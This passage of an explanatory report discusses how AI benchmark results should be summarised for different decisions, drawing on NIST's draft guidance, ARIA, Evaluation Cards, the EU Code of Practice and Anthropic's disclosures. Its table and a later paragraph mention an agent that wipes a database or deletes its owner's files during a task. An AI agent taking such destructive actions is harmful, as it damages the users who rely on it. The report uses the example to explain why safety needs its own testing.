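| Choose between systems | Average on the same items, weighted by the buyer's workload, with the margin of error for the difference | The items resemble the buyer's work, and losses add up | Comparing each system's best of ten passes would put B about 3 points ahead of A, although their true averages are equal |
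| Decide whether to automate a given job | Success rate at the job's level of difficulty, from a curve, with results for repeated runs | The scale orders tasks correctly for this system, and the user can place the job on it | The average suggests that A will do a level 5 job 60% of the time, when it never will |
| Check a danger threshold | Best result after thorough elicitation, with the number of attempts | The testers' tools, skill and budget match those of a capable attacker | A 10% average looks reassuring, but an attacker with 20 independent tries would succeed 88% of the time |
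| Set limits of safe use | Worst results under each condition, with their severity and an upper bound on the failure rate | The trials are independent and cover real conditions, and the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it | An agent that wipes a database in one job out of 1,000 can still average 99.9% |
| Repair a system | Types of failure with counts, from transcripts of both failed and successful runs | The sample follows a fixed rule, and readers agree on the categories | The average drops after an update, but the developer can't tell whether the agent misread its instructions or lacked a file |

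The buyer in the first row also has to decide whether to give every system the same prompt. The network's guide says that systems should always be scored the same way, but their prompts and settings can differ. If the firm will use one standard prompt whichever system it buys, the test should use that prompt. If its engineers will adapt the prompt to the system, a system they could have made work may score poorly on a common prompt.

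The second decision depends on whether a person will check the output. Princeton University's comment on NIST's draft guidance says that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person but inadequate for working alone. Suppose a firm has 200 jobs a day that take ten minutes each by hand, and checking the agent's work takes two minutes per job. If the checker catches every error and redoes the 20 failed jobs, the work takes 10 hours of staff time a day instead of 33. Without a checker, the work takes no staff time, but 20 mistakes a day reach customers.

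The third and fourth decisions are easy to confuse because both concern safety. One depends on the most help a system can give someone who is trying to cause harm, and the other on the worst it does to users who mean no harm. For example, a model that fails every test of hacking ability may still delete its owner's files.

An evaluation often has to serve several of these decisions at once. NIST has planned one way to do this in its ARIA programme, which tests AI systems with human users. *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes the result as a tree, "not a single real-valued score". Each node summarises the nodes below it with a weighted average, a plot, a written summary or a mixture. A buyer can read the top of the tree, while an engineer can follow one branch down.

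A tree is better than a single average because it attaches the detail to the headline. But most people will probably read only the top, so the choice of summary there still matters. If it is a weighted average, good accuracy results can hide a safety problem, which is why Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score.

An organisation can also tailor the test itself. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft, sets out four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Such an assessment should fit that organisation's decision better than a public benchmark would, but its results will be harder to compare with anyone else's. A tailored test is therefore more useful for deciding whether to automate a job than for drawing up a shortlist of systems.

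### What the guidance asks for

The main American guidance is a draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to the Princeton comment, the draft tells evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", to qualify their claims and, as an emerging practice, to release transcripts. An evaluator could consider reporting both, publish only an average and still claim to have followed the first recommendation.

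The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and recommend that evaluators report how much each task's results vary between runs. They also want it to describe releasing transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. The international network's guide still cited it in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

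Reuel and colleagues present *Evaluation Cards* as both a proposal and a working website. They drew its list of fields from 52 papers on evaluation practice and refined the site through interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The site attaches each score to a path with five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite index, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the metric. In their example, GPT-5 is said to score 0.994 on MATH, and the path shows that this figure is accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of MATH-500, as listed by the company Artificial Analysis. Without the path, a reader might take it for a score on the whole of MATH.

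The site also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that come only from the developer, and scores that may not be comparable. It has one view for researchers and another for policy readers. This keeps the headline number while showing its weaknesses, and evaluators don't have to fill in every field. But the site can only display published information, so if the evaluator kept the item scores private, readers can't see anything more detailed than an average.

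European rules put more weight on how developers test than on how they summarise. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers may show compliance in other ways. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules.

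Appendix 3 of that chapter covers evaluation. According to the international network's summary, a developer's tests must have internal validity (the result is not an artefact of the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again). A developer who reported an average without settings or item scores would find it very hard to demonstrate reproducibility.

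The appendix also requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched both to the abilities of people who might misuse the model and to its expected use. Matching the abilities of potential misusers amounts to requiring a best-case result. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that developers must have independent evaluators test their models, unless they can't find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similar safety is judged partly by comparable benchmark performance. Benchmark averages can therefore help exempt a model from outside testing, although two models with the same average may have very different worst cases.

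### What one developer disclosed

Developers publish most of their safety results in *system cards*, the long reports that accompany a new model. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, compares eight developers' disclosures with the code's requirement on elicitation. It notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic allowed flexible token limits in its tests of hacking ability and reported pass@5 in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

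Pass@5 suits a danger threshold but is much less informative about ordinary use. A laboratory that wanted to use the model for legitimate biology would also need the single-attempt rate and some indication of which tasks the model fails. The item scores would supply both. If the tasks were too dangerous to publish, Anthropic could still release the scores by task type and difficulty.
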